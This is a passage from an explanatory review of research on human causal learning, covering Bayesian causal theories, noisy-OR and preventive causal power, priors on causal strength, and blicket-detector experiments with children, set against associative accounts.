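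Two further results are hard to explain in purely Bayesian terms. If people were reporting the probability of an arrow, their ratings should fall as they see more records of the same kind. Doubling the herb data to 96 patients would lower the probability from 0.36 to 0.30, and it would keep falling with more data. In *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, participants kept seeing patients and rating a drug after the first 48, and the illusion persisted. The second result comes from signal detection analysis, which separately measures how well people distinguish real relations from null ones and how readily they answer "yes" in general. In an experiment in *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, participants judged whether a chemical helped bacteria to survive. Frequent survival made them readier to report a cause but no better or worse at detecting one. In related experiments,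 a larger reward for correctly reporting a cause had the same effect. A reward can rationally change what people choose to report, but it gives them no evidence about whether the chemical works.

*Illusory or normative?* offers another defence of the people who see these causes: they may not be assuming that there is no confounding. Participants judged a medicine that had no effect on recovery. They attributed recoveries without it to hidden causes, such as stronger immunity, a milder illness or spontaneous recovery, and thought these causes less likely in the patients who recovered with the medicine. Those who credited the medicine alone for these patients' recovery gave it the highest ratings.

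The equation for causal power shows the effect of this belief. With the herb, 75% of patients recovered. If 75% would have recovered anyway, the herb's power is zero. If a person thinks only half would have, the power is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and if none would have, it is 0.75. The person no longer treats recoveries without the herb as evidence against it, because they attribute those recoveries to something that supposedly affected only the untreated. The reasoning is valid given that belief, which is often reasonable outside the laboratory because people with mild illnesses are less likely to take medicine.

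Random assignment would remove the grounds for that belief, because immunity and mild illness should then be equally common in both groups. Yet in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated*, telling participants that patients had been assigned at random did not weaken their causal illusions. Perhaps they did not see why random assignment mattered. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* found that teaching the scientific method helps somewhat, which suggests that some people can use the untreated cases properly once they know what a comparison group is for.

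## Causal theories: how prior knowledge enters

Every calculation in the last section compared the same two graphs, leaving out those in which a virus's mutation switches on the ray or a hidden factor causes both. The calculations were also based on the assumption that a cause can only raise the probability of its effect. People bring such assumptions to a problem before they see any data. Griffiths and Tenenbaum trace them to the learner's causal theory, which has three parts.

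### The three parts of a theory

The ontology lists the types of things in a domain, how many there are of each, and what can be true of them. The plausible relations give the probability that one thing affects another, depending on their types. The functional form specifies how the causes of an effect combine to determine its probability. The table shows how these parts work in the studies of chemicals, genes and mice.

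| Part of the theory | Content for the mouse studies | What it generates |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology | Chemicals, genes and mice; a mouse may receive a chemical and may express a gene | The variables |
| Plausible relations | Any chemical affects any gene with probability p, in all mice alike; nothing else affects anything | The arrows, and the prior of each graph |
| Functional form | Noisy-OR, with every strength from 0 to 1 equally likely | The probability of the data under each graph |

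For one chemical, one gene and three mice, the ontology yields six variables, which record whether each mouse received the injection and whether each mouse expressed the gene. Six variables allow 3,781,503 graphs, and the plausible relations eliminate all but two. Injecting one mouse does nothing to the others, genes do not cause injections, and a chemical that acts on the gene in one mouse acts on it in every mouse. So either the arrow from injection to expression exists in all the mice, with prior probability p, or it exists in none, with prior probability 1 − p. These are the two graphs of the last section, where p was 0.5.

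Two chemicals and two genes allow four possible arrows, each present or absent, which makes 2⁴ = 16 graphs. A graph with k arrows has prior probability pᵏ(1 − p)⁴⁻ᵏ. For p = 0.3, the priors are as follows.

| Arrows | Graphs | Prior of each graph | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2401 | 0.2401 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.1029 | 0.4116 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.0441 | 0.2646 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.0189 | 0.0756 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |

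When p is below one half, each extra arrow makes a graph less probable, so the belief that most chemicals do not affect most genes leads to a preference for simple graphs.

The same theory covers five chemicals and ten genes, where the 50 possible arrows allow about a million billion graphs. Because the theory treats each gene separately, a learner only has to compare 32 graphs for each gene.

### Why a graph cannot hold this knowledge

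Each variable in a causal graph stands for a particular fact, such as whether a certain mouse received a certain chemical, and the arrows connect these variables. A graph therefore cannot express the general belief that any chemical may affect any gene, which also covers chemicals that nobody has made yet. In logical terms, a causal graphical model is a probabilistic version of propositional logic, which has only particular statements. Expressing a general belief requires a richer language that can refer to everything of a type.

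Griffiths and Tenenbaum compare a causal theory to a grammar. The grammar of English is a set of rules that generates the possible structures of all English sentences, and a listener uses it to work out which structure a particular sentence has. Similarly, a causal theory generates possible causal graphs, graphs generate events, and a learner uses the theory and the observed events to infer the graph.

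They also use the comparison with language to answer the worry that causal learning requires more computation than people can manage. The number of a sentence's possible structures grows exponentially with its length, yet people understand speech as they hear it. They argue that people should therefore have the resources for causal learning too. This is suggestive at best, since listeners may rely on mental machinery that serves only language.

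A theory of this kind contains much less detail than a description of mechanisms. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to explain how devices such as crossbows and helicopters work, and found that people greatly overestimated how much they knew. If causal learning depended on detailed knowledge of mechanisms, it is hard to see how people could learn much. On Griffiths and Tenenbaum's account, they need only a sense of whether some mechanism could exist and what kind of relation it would produce. Halley had no more than that to work with, because Newton's theory described the form of gravity's influence but did not explain how gravity works. The account also explains how people can discover a causal relation before looking for its mechanism.

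### Evidence for types and plausible relations

Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng tested whether people use types when they learn about causes. Participants learned which of 15 chemicals tended to make a plant bloom, and could group the chemicals by colour or by shape. They settled on the grouping that gave the strongest causal relation. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 90% of plants bloom with warm-coloured chemicals and 10% with the rest, but that dividing the chemicals by shape gives 60% and 40%. People would then conclude that warm-coloured chemicals cause blooming, and would expect a new warm-coloured chemical to do so too. This is good evidence that people reason about types, but these participants worked out the relevant types from the data, whereas in the mouse theory they are given in advance.

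The evidence that people know which causal relations are plausible comes largely from children. Shultz's young children, who matched the lamp to the spot of light and the fan to the blown-out candle, also expected a tuning fork rather than a lamp to make a box resonate. With three devices and three effects, there are nine possible arrows from device to effect, and so 512 possible graphs. A child who allows each effect only its natural cause has three possible arrows and eight graphs to consider. If the candle goes out while all three devices are running, that child can identify the fan as the cause without further trials. Some of the children's expectations came from handling the objects during the experiment, so they didn't bring all of this knowledge with them to the laboratory.

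Barbara Koslowski and colleagues found that people consider a causal relation more plausible when they hear of a possible mechanism, and less plausible when they learn that the most likely mechanisms are ruled out. In the Bayesian account, such information raises or lowers p, which can matter as much as the data. Someone who starts with p = 0.5 ends at 0.97 after the eight trials in the last section, which gave a likelihood ratio of 31.25, while someone who starts with p = 0.01 ends at only 0.24.

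### Causes that prevent, and questions about difference

The noisy-OR does not apply to a vaccine or a painkiller. For these, Cheng used a functional form called the noisy-AND-NOT. The background produces the effect with probability w₀, and the cause, when present, blocks it with probability w₁, independently of the background. The effect occurs only if the background produces it and the cause fails to block it:

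P(e | c) = w₀(1 − w₁)

If both strengths are 1, this becomes the logical statement that the effect occurs when the background is present and the cause is not. Subtracting w₀ gives ΔP = −w₀w₁, and therefore

preventive causal power = w₁ = −ΔP / P(e | not c)

If 40 of 60 untreated mice catch a virus and 10 of 60 treated mice do, ΔP is −0.5 and the preventive power is 0.5/0.667 = 0.75. The treatment protected about 30 of the 40 treated mice that would otherwise have caught the virus.

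The same data can support different conclusions under different functional forms. The next table gives the probability that an arrow exists, starting from even prior odds, when the effect is equally common with and without the cause. The generic form lets the cause raise or lower the probability of the effect.

| Effect with cause and without | Noisy-OR | Generic | Noisy-AND-NOT |
|---|---|---|---|
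| 8/8 and 8/8 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 6/8 and 6/8 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 4/8 and 4/8 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 2/8 and 2/8 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0/8 and 0/8 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

The noisy-AND-NOT column is the noisy-OR column in reverse order, because preventing an effect is the same as producing its absence. It is therefore easiest to tell that a treatment is useless when everyone falls ill. The generic column peaks in the middle, where random variation could most easily obscure a real difference.

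Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested these predictions by asking three groups different questions about comparable tables. As described earlier, 73 people judged a cause and 47 judged a difference between species. The other 67 rated how far a chemical prevents mice from catching a virus. The table shows the rank-order correlations between the models' predictions and the average ratings.

| Question | Noisy-OR | Generic | Noisy-AND-NOT |
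|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chemical cause it? | .971 | .957 | −.732 |
| Do the species differ? | .850 | .975 | −.336 |
| Does the chemical prevent it? | −.721 | .930 | .971 |

A different form fits best for each question, but the correlations alone are weak evidence because much simpler measures come close. ΔP reaches a correlation of .968 on the first two questions if its sign is ignored on the second, and preventive causal power matches the noisy-AND-NOT exactly on the third. The tables with a ΔP of zero are again the better test. As the effect became rarer in these tables, ratings fell for causes and rose for preventers, and both trends were statistically significant. The variation among answers about species narrowly missed significance (p = .051). So the experiment supports the two forms for causes better than the generic one.

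Functional form also covers how quantities combine and how long effects take. Zelazo and Shultz compared a balance beam with a ramp on which one object slides down and pushes another. The outcome depends on the difference between the two weights on the beam, and on their ratio on the ramp. Adults treated the two differently, but five-year-olds tended to use one rule for both. Shanks and colleagues found that people have trouble learning a causal relation if the effect comes more than two seconds after the cause. Buehner and colleagues reduced this difficulty by giving people a reason to expect a delay.

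Different mechanisms can share a functional form. Laura Schulz and Alison Gopnik showed children flowers that might make a toy monkey sneeze and animals that might scare a toy rabbit. In each case, two candidates did nothing alone, a third produced the effect alone, and all three together produced it. Most children chose the third candidate, 78% with the flowers and 67% with the animals. Schulz and Gopnik concluded that children learn causes in the same way whatever the domain. Griffiths and Tenenbaum reply that the children may have had two theories, one biological and one psychological, which happened to have the same form. This experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations because both predict the same choices.

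### How strong people expect causes to be

The mouse theory treats every causal strength as equally likely before any data arrive. Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*, propose that people instead expect causes to be "sparse and strong", meaning few in number and powerful. This is a version of the old preference for simple explanations, and it would apply even to things that people know nothing about. For a cause that produces its effect, the prior on the two strengths is proportional to

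e^(−α(w₀ + 1 − w₁)) + e^(−α(1 − w₀ + w₁))

The left-hand term is largest when the candidate always works and the background never does, and the right-hand term is largest in the opposite case. The number α sets how firmly people hold the expectation, and α = 0 gives the uniform prior. At α = 5, the value Lu and colleagues chose, each extreme is about 74 times as probable as a case where both causes always work. A strong background is therefore a reason to expect a weak candidate.

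Such a prior speeds up learning when the world matches it. For the eight trials in which the effect always occurs with the cause and never without it, the likelihood ratio for the arrow rises from 31 under uniform strengths to about 170 at α = 5. (This calculation gives the background on the graph without an arrow the same prior, averaged over w₁.)

The main evidence on how people judge whether a cause exists comes from *Modeling Causal Learning Using Bayesian Generic Priors on Generative and Preventive Powers* (Lu, Yuille and colleagues, 2006). Participants saw rows of frowning and smiling cartoon faces, which represented allergy patients with and without headaches, and rated how likely it was that a medicine produced or relieved the headaches. Across 30 conditions, ratings correlated at .94 with an early version of the sparse-and-strong model and at .71 with uniform priors. People paid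 more attention to causal power and the base rate, and less to the number of patients, than uniform priors predict. They also rated preventers higher than matching producers in nine of the ten comparisons where the base rate was not ideal for revealing the cause. Uniform priors predict no difference, because of the symmetry in the table above.

Lu and colleagues had chosen α to suit this experiment, so its .94 overstates the model's accuracy. They then kept α fixed for two further experiments. In one, people were more confident about a near-perfect relation in 16 patients (85 on a 100-point scale) than about a weaker relation in 128. Uniform priors predict the opposite order. Lu and colleagues calculated that uniform priors also predict a confidence below 50 for the 16 patients, but the wrong order is stronger evidence against these priors because that figure depends on how the model's output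 was converted into ratings. If all eight patients who had the medicine developed headaches and none of the eight others did, the probability of an arrow under uniform priors is above 0.999.

Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, measured the prior directly instead of proposing a formula for it. They used iterated learning, in which a computer uses each person's answers to generate the data that person sees next. Participants saw how many of 16 DNA fragments expressed a gene without a certain protein, and how many of 16 did with it. They then estimated how many of 100 fragments would express the gene without the protein, which gives w₀, and how many of 100 inactive fragments the protein would switch on, which gives w₁. The computer used these two strengths in a noisy-OR to generate the next set of data at random, and the participant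 judged that set the same way, for twelve rounds.

Suppose the gene appears in 3 of 16 fragments without the protein and in 7 of 16 with it. Causal power is 0.31, but someone who expects strong causes might answer 0.4. The next data are generated using that answer as the protein's strength, so the next answer tends to be higher again. Over many rounds, the starting strength has less and less effect on the answers.

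Under ideal conditions, the answers end up distributed exactly as the prior. Suppose people draw each answer h at random from their posterior, P(h | d), and the computer draws the data d from P(d | h). If the answers already follow the prior P(h), the data follow P(d), the sum of P(d | h)P(h) over all h. The next answers then follow the sum of P(h′ | d)P(d) over all d, which is again the prior, P(h′). Chains with this property generally converge to the prior wherever they start.

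Answers from the 432 participants about the candidate cause settled by the third round and averaged about 80 out of 100 at the end. People expected the candidate cause to be strong whether or not the background cause was. Answers also clustered at all four corners, where each strength is close to 0 or 1, so people expected nearly deterministic relations. Under the sparse-and-strong prior, two of these corners should be among the least probable combinations of strengths.

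The finding that people expect a strong candidate is the more secure of the two. Answers about the background had not settled after twelve rounds. In the version where proteins switch genes on, they averaged 40 in chains that began with a weak background and 59 in chains that began with a strong one, so part of the apparent lack of competition could be left over from the starting values. The method also assumes that people sample their answers from their beliefs. If people always gave their single best guess, the answers could settle somewhere else. Researchers presumably have some reason to suspect the proteins they test, so people may expect the candidates in an experiment to be strong without expecting the same of causes in general.

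Yeung and Griffiths therefore checked the measured prior against new judgments of causal strength from another 432 people, using 810 data sets that evenly covered the range of possible proportions.

| Prior | Correlation, producing causes | Correlation, preventing causes | Typical error, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured by iterated learning | .90 | .91 | 13.5 |
| Uniform | .88 | .87 | 16.7 |
| Sparse and strong, α = 5 | .67 | .87 | 21.6 |

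The sparse-and-strong model fit best here with α = 0.5, which makes its prior almost uniform. This is strong evidence against it as an account of how people judge strength. It bears less on the ratings of Lu and colleagues' headache patients, which concerned whether a cause exists. A simple expectation that candidate causes are strong might explain much of that evidence too, but these data do not test that possibility.

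### Explanation or redescription

A critic could raise against Griffiths and Tenenbaum the same objection they raise against associative theories. People believe that a switch controls a light after flicking it once, but they don't accept a psychological theory after seeing one participant's response. An associative theorist can say that people have a high learning rate for switches and a low one for experiments, but Griffiths and Tenenbaum object that this only redescribes the data. Yet they write one theory for chemicals, whose strengths can take any value, and another for machines, whose causes nearly always work. If a modeller writes the theory after seeing how quickly people learn, it too only redescribes the data.

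They reply that a theory, once written down, makes predictions about tasks it was not written for. Schulz and Gopnik showed children a machine that might respond to magnetic buttons or to speech, and a person who might giggle at silly faces or at the flick of a switch. At first all the children picked the cause from the matching domain, buttons for the machine and silly faces for the person. After seeing both buttons fail and speech succeed, 75% picked speech, and after the corresponding evidence about the person, 81% picked the switch. Griffiths and Tenenbaum modelled this with a theory that gives causes from the matching domain a probability of 0.4 and other causes 0.1. The evidence was so clear that these probabilities hardly affect the result, but the theory implies that they should matter when the evidence is ambiguous.

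Elizabeth Bonawitz, Griffiths and Schulz tested this with four- and five-year-olds. In one storybook, a rabbit is scared, eats something and then gets a tummy ache. Suppose the prior probability of causing tummy aches is 0.1 for fear and 0.4 for each food, a cause always produces its effect, and nothing else gives rabbits tummy aches. The probability that fear is a cause is then 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.22. Other children heard a longer version, in which the rabbit is scared on seven days, eats something different each time and always gets a tummy ache. If fear is not a cause, all seven foods must be, and the probability of that is 0.4⁷, or about 0.0016. The probability that fear is a cause rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0016), or about 0.99.

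Children who heard the short story mostly blamed the food, and more of them blamed fear after the longer one. The theory correctly predicted the direction of this new result but overstated its size, and in a replication only 60% chose fear. Griffiths and Tenenbaum also kept the two probabilities from the earlier experiment but cut the chance that a cause fails from 0.1 to 0.001, which leaves some room to argue that the model redescribes the data rather than predicting it.

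Measuring the theory's content independently is a stronger defence, and Yeung and Griffiths did this in part. They repeated iterated learning with a machine that detects a special kind of pencil lead, medicines that disturb hormones, music that makes dogs wag their tails, and psychics who make molecules emit light. They measured how far people's answers lay from the nearest deterministic corner, on a scale from 0 to about 71. The average distance was 17 for the machine, 19 for the medicines, 22 for the music and 24 for the psychics. Adjacent scenarios did not differ reliably, but the machine differed clearly from the music and the psychics. People do expect machines to be more reliable, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed to explain fast learning.

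The finer differences between domains may matter less. When Yeung and Griffiths used each of these priors to predict the judgments about proteins and genes, all of them did better than the uniform prior, and the prior measured with music and dogs did better than the one measured with proteins and genes.

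## Learning a cause from one or a few observations

People expect machines to work more reliably than medicines, and this lets them learn about machines from very few observations. Psychologists have studied such learning mostly with the blicket detector, which Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. It is a box that lights up and plays music when a "blicket" touches it. Some blocks are blickets and others are not, and a block's appearance gives no clue. A child hears that blickets make the machine go, watches a few blocks go on it, alone or in pairs, and then says which ones are blickets. (The experimenter secretly controls the machine.)

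### How much one trial is worth

Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe the detector with a causal theory of the same three-part kind as their theory of chemicals and mice. Each block has probability p of being a blicket, whatever the other blocks are. Only blickets affect the detector, and every blicket affects it. The functional form is again the noisy-OR, but the strengths can no longer take any value. In the strict version, the deterministic theory, the machine never starts without a blicket and never fails with one. In a looser version, the probabilistic theory, it makes occasional errors. (A machine that needed two blickets at once would follow another rule, and how people learn which rule applies is a separate question.)

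A single trial is far more informative when causal strengths are known in advance. Suppose one block goes on the machine and the machine lights up. If causes can have any strength, as chemicals can, the likelihood ratio for an arrow from the block is 1.5, the same as for the doctor with one recovered patient. Now suppose the machine lights up by itself on 10% of trials, and a blicket has a 90% chance of making it light up. The machine then lights up with probability 0.91 if the block is a blicket and 0.1 if it is not, so the ratio is 9.1. If the machine always lights up for blickets and never otherwise, one trial is enough to tell whether the block is a blicket.

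| What the learner expects of the cause | Likelihood ratio after one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Any strength is equally likely | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Errors on about one trial in ten | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| No errors | infinite | 0 |

This explains the earlier contrast between light switches, which belong in the bottom row, and psychology experiments, which belong in the top one.

### Backwards blocking

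Suppose blocks a and b go on the machine together and it lights up. Then a goes on alone, and the machine lights up again. Most people now think it less likely that b is a blicket, although b was not on the machine the second time. Psychologists call this backwards blocking.

Two blocks allow four graphs: no arrow to the machine, an arrow from a only, an arrow from b only, and arrows from both. Their priors are (1 − p)², p(1 − p), p(1 − p) and p². Under the deterministic theory, each graph gives any set of events a likelihood of either 1 or 0, so every trial simply eliminates some graphs. When the two blocks work together, the graph without arrows drops out, and

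P(a is a blicket) = [p(1 − p) + p²] / [2p(1 − p) + p²] = 1 / (2 − p)

The same holds for b. When a works alone, the graph with an arrow from b only drops out too. Block a is now certainly a blicket, and

P(b is a blicket) = p² / [p(1 − p) + p²] = p

If one block in six is a blicket, then among 36 pairs there are 25 with no blicket, five in which only *a* is a blicket, five in which only *b* is, and one in which both are. Once the pair has set off the detector, 11 pairs remain possible, and *a* is a blicket in six of them. Once *a* has set off the detector alone, only those six remain, and *b* is a blicket in one of them.

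| p | a or b at the start | a or b after both work together | a after a works alone | b after a works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 5/6 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.83 |

This is explaining away. The success of a alone cancels the evidence that the pair's success had given for b, but gives no evidence against b, so the probability that b is a blicket returns to its starting value. When blickets are common, the pair's success is unsurprising and raises that probability very little, so it then falls very little.

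### What four-year-olds infer

Gopnik, Sobel and colleagues showed children two sequences of trials in 2001, and Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik used three others in 2004. The table gives the percentage of answers in which four-year-olds called each block a blicket. It also gives the probabilities Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculated with p = 1/3, for a machine that errs on about 10% of trials and for causes of any strength.

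| Trials | Children: a, b | Machine with 10% errors: a, b | Any strength: a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a works alone, b fails alone, both work together twice | 91%, 16% | 0.99, 0.07 | 0.65, 0.25 |
| a works alone three times, b fails once and then works twice | 97%, 78% | 1.00, 0.81 | 0.52, 0.28 |
| Both work together twice, a fails alone | 0%, 100% | 0.13, 0.90 | 0.29, 0.56 |
| Both work together twice, a works alone | 100%, 34% | 0.93, 0.41 | 0.49, 0.40 |
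| a works alone once, b works alone twice | 94%, 100% | 0.82, 0.98 | 0.38, 0.43 |

In the top two rows, the machine lit up on all three trials with a and on two of the three with b, so a child who only counted would give the same answers for both rows. Instead, children called b a blicket in 16% of cases when it had set off the machine only together with a, and in 78% when it had done so by itself.

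The deterministic theory cannot handle the second row. A block that fails once and then works is impossible on every graph, so all the likelihoods are zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer. Allowing for errors solves this. Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the 10% themselves, so the exact match matters less than the contrast with the last column, where every probability is between 0.25 and 0.65. Children were much surer than that after three to six trials.

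Backwards blocking seems to be harder than the inference in the third row, where a's failure proves that b is a blicket. According to *Investigating the development of causal inference by studying variability* (2018), most two-year-olds can make that inference, but most 19-month-olds cannot.

### Pencils with super lead

The theory also predicts that children's answers about b should depend on how common they think blickets are. Sobel and colleagues showed four-year-olds 12 blocks, of which either two or ten worked, and then gave them the backwards-blocking trials with two new blocks. Nearly all the children said that a was a blicket in both conditions. They tended to say that b was not a blicket when blickets were rare, and that it was when blickets were common.

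Children answer only yes or no, so Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues (*Bayes and blickets*, 2011) tested 60 students to get graded judgments. They used golf pencils, some of which supposedly contained "super lead". The detector was a disguised coffee maker, and the experimenter controlled when it went off. Each student saw 12 pencils placed on the detector, and 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of them set it off, depending on the group. The students then rated from 1 to 7 how likely each of two new pencils, *a* and *b*, was to contain super lead. They rated both again after the two pencils set off the detector together, and once more after pencil *a* set it off alone.

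The starting ratings rose with the number of super-pencils in training. After the pair worked, ratings rose clearly in the groups that had seen two or four super-pencils, but not in the other three. The theory predicts a smaller rise when super-pencils are common, but for the group that had seen six it predicts a rise from 0.50 to 0.67, which should have been visible. After pencil a worked alone, all 60 students rated it 7. Ratings of pencil b returned to their starting level in four groups and ended slightly below it in the group that had seen six.

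Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the average ratings with four Bayesian models that differ only in functional form.

| Functional form | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | .973 |
| Errors on about 10% of trials | .950 |
| Noisy-OR, any strength | .648 |
| Generic, where a cause may raise or lower the probability | .570 |

The bottom two models learn too slowly because two trials give them almost no information. The gap between the top two is too small to mean much. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took p from the students' own starting ratings, so a third of the 30 data points were bound to fit well. This did not inflate the result, since Griffiths and colleagues still got .97 when they set p to the proportion in training, which left no number to adjust. Cheng's causal power reached only .325 because it gives a pencil a power of 1 once it has been on the detector, whether super-pencils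 are rare or common.

### When no trial settles the matter

A student could produce these ratings without any Bayesian calculation. The detector responds to a by itself, so a is a super-pencil. The student can't deduce anything about b, so they rate it by how common super-pencils are. Griffiths and colleagues call this strategy "deduction, with a default to base rate", and it predicts the same final ratings as the Bayesian model.

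To separate the two, they ran an experiment in which no pencil ever worked alone. Pencils a and b set off the detector together, and then a and c did. Either a is a super-pencil, which has prior probability p, or it is not and both b and c are, which has prior probability (1 − p)p². Therefore

P(a) = p / [p + (1 − p)p²] = 1 / [1 + p(1 − p)]

P(b) = P(c) = [p² + (1 − p)p²] / [p + (1 − p)p²] = p(2 − p) / [1 + p(1 − p)]

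With p = 1/6, pencil a would be a super-pencil in 36 of 216 sets of three pencils. In five other sets, b and c would both be super-pencils but a would not, so 41 sets fit the trials. The probability that a is a super-pencil is therefore 36/41, or about 0.88. Pencil b is a super-pencil in those five sets and in six of the 36 where a is one, so its probability is 11/41, or about 0.27, and the same is true of c.

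Twenty students saw two super-pencils among 12 in training, then watched these trials and gave ratings from 0 to 10. The table shows the theory's probabilities multiplied by ten, first with p set from the training and then with p set from the students' own starting rating.

| | Start | a and b after they work together | a at the end | b and c at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
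| Deterministic theory, p = 1/6 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| Deterministic theory, p = 0.248 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 3.7 |

The students rated a more cautiously than the theory predicted, but their ratings moved in the right direction at each step. Their rating of b fell from the first trial to the second, even though b was not on the detector in the second and nothing had proved that a was a super-pencil. Deduction with a default would leave the ratings of all three pencils at the starting level, because the trials do not prove whether any one pencil is a super-pencil.

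A preference for the simplest explanation doesn't account for people's judgments any better. In *Theory-Based Causal Inference*, Tenenbaum and Griffiths considered the rule that people assume as few hidden causes as possible. Under this rule only *a* would be a super-pencil, but students rated *b* and *c* as more likely to be super-pencils than they had at the start. The rule also fails for backwards blocking when blickets are common, because people then still think *b* is probably a blicket. The Bayesian calculation does favour graphs with fewer arrows, but only to a degree determined by *p*.

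The experiment provides less evidence about functional form. The deterministic theory's predictions correlated with the ratings at .979, and those of the noisy-OR with any strength correlated at .983. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that the noisy-OR's probabilities were very different from the ratings, a difference that correlation does not measure.

Griffiths and colleagues also gave 16 four-year-olds a version with blocks, after showing them that blickets were rare. The children identified block a as a blicket more often than b or c. They then saw a new pair work together and called each of those blocks a blicket 87% of the time, also more often than b or c. The theory predicts this order, with a probability of 0.55 for each block in the new pair and 0.27 for each of b and c. A simple count of successes would not separate the new pair from b and c, because all four blocks had worked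 once with a partner. The children's 87% is well above the predicted 55%, so the results support the order the theory predicts but not the probabilities themselves.

### Learning rates and the fictitious multiplier

An associative theory can produce fast learning if each trial changes the associations a lot. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the strength of each cue present changes by a learning rate multiplied by the difference between the outcome and the total strength of the cues present. With a rate of 0.4, two successes together bring a and b to 0.48 each. If a then works alone, it rises to 0.69, and if it fails, it drops to 0.29. Either way, b stays at 0.48, because the rule never changes the strength of an absent cue. Yet 34% of the children's answers called b a blicket after a had worked, and 100% did so after it had failed.

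Later associative models avoid this problem by weakening cues that are absent when the effect occurs. It is harder for them to explain why people who see the same trials reach different conclusions. The super-pencil groups saw identical trials with a and b, and differed only in the 12 pencils they had seen before. In another of these experiments, adults saw a new pencil fail alone and then work twice with a pencil that worked by itself. They rated the new pencil 3.75 out of 10 if they had first seen the detector behave erratically, and 0.58 if it had been reliable. Changing the learning rate could reproduce each result, but as with light switches, the change itself would need an explanation.

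This does not refute every associative account. All the pencils look alike, so strength learned from the training pencils could carry over to new ones. Griffiths and colleagues accept that some extended associative model could probably fit their results, but doubt that it would be as simple as theirs. Supporters of associative learning dispute that the Bayesian approach has the advantage. *Maybe this old dinosaur isn't extinct* (2011) argues that Bayesian models have added little to our understanding of human causal reasoning.

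Constraint-based learning also works poorly with so few observations, because its independence tests need far more than three or four trials. In 2004 Gopnik and colleagues suggested that learners might apply a "large fictitious multiplier" to the sample, treating each event as if it had happened many times.

Suppose a constraint-based learner copies the backwards-blocking trials a hundred times and includes the moments when the machine was empty and silent. Its tests will show that the machine lights up whenever a is on it and that b makes no further difference, so it will keep the arrow from a and drop the arrow from b. This matches what most children say when blickets are rare. But the learner would reach the same conclusion if ten blocks in twelve were blickets, when children say that b is one too. Griffiths and Tenenbaum find it hard to see how a constraint-based method could use p, the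 prior probability that a block is a blicket. Such a method also treats each graph as either consistent with the data or not, so it cannot account for the students' intermediate ratings.

Their other objection is that people do not use the multiplier everywhere. In one of Buehner and Cheng's tables, six of eight exposed viruses mutated and four of eight unexposed ones did. Chi-square is 1.07, far below the 3.84 that the usual test requires. If a learner counts every virus a hundred times, chi-square becomes 107, and the learner should be certain that the ray causes mutation. People are not certain in such cases. One could restrict the multiplier to machines on the grounds that they are reliable, but the Bayesian theory already assumes this.

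### Do young children really revise their beliefs?

Four-year-olds chose b less often when a worked alone than when a failed alone, and Sobel and colleagues concluded that a's success had lowered the children's opinion of b. But a's failure proves that b is a blicket, so this difference could arise even if a's success did not change their opinion. McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues (2009), in *Cue Competition Effects and Young Children's Causal and Counterfactual Inferences*, used a better comparison, in which a and b work together and then an unrelated block works alone. The unrelated block's success gives no reason to doubt b. Five-year-olds chose b less often after a had worked alone than in this control, but four-year-olds did not.

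The four-year-olds' answers need not count against the Bayesian account. The probability that b is a blicket should stay at 1/(2 − p) in the control and fall to p after a works alone. The difference is 0.38 when p is 1/6, 0.17 when p is 1/2 and only 0.03 when p is 0.8, so children who think that most blocks are blickets should barely revise their judgment of b.

The same difficulty affects a later challenge. Benton, Kamper and colleagues (2024), in *Don't throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater*, tested five- and six-year-olds with three blocks that worked together. When one block then worked alone, the children chose the other two less often than in a control. When two of the three then worked together instead, the children did not revise their answers. Benton and colleagues suggest that children switch to simple associations when they have too much to keep track of. A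 fourth block adds only one association but doubles the number of graphs from eight to 16.

They also compared a Bayesian model with a small network that learns associations, and the network fitted slightly better. Its typical error was 0.15 in the easier experiment and 0.13 in the harder one, against 0.17 and 0.16 for the Bayesian model. However, they tried the Bayesian model only with p at 0.5 or higher. A value of 0.5 is a reasonable guess, since one of the two shapes in the warm-up was a blicket. At that value, the probability that a block seen only in the first step is a blicket should fall from 0.57 to 0.50 in both experiments. The lack of revision in the harder experiment is therefore close to the Bayesian prediction. The children in the easier one revised more than predicted, which a lower p might explain.

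Beaton and Benton (2024), in *Dancing on the ceiling*, taught some four- and five-year-olds that two blickets fill a meter further than one, and others that two fill it no further. If the effects add up, and a alone fills the meter as far as a and b together, then b cannot be a blicket. If they do not add up, the probability that b is a blicket should only return to p. Four-year-olds chose b less often than in the control only after learning that the effects add up. Five-year-olds did so whichever rule they had learned, and even without training.

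The Bayesian model fitted the five-year-olds much better than an associative network did, with typical errors of 0.10 to 0.12 against 0.18 to 0.24. It also fitted the four-year-olds better after the additive training. The network fitted the other two groups of four-year-olds slightly better, with errors of 0.066 against 0.075 in one group and 0.079 against 0.10 in the other. There were 26 four-year-olds across the three groups. For the two groups that the network fitted better, the best-fitting value of p, the prior probability that a block is a blicket, was 0.8. At that value the Bayesian model also predicts almost no revision. Sobel and colleagues had set p by training children with 12 blocks, but Beaton and Benton did not, so their data cannot show whether these children reasoned by association or expected most blocks to be blickets.

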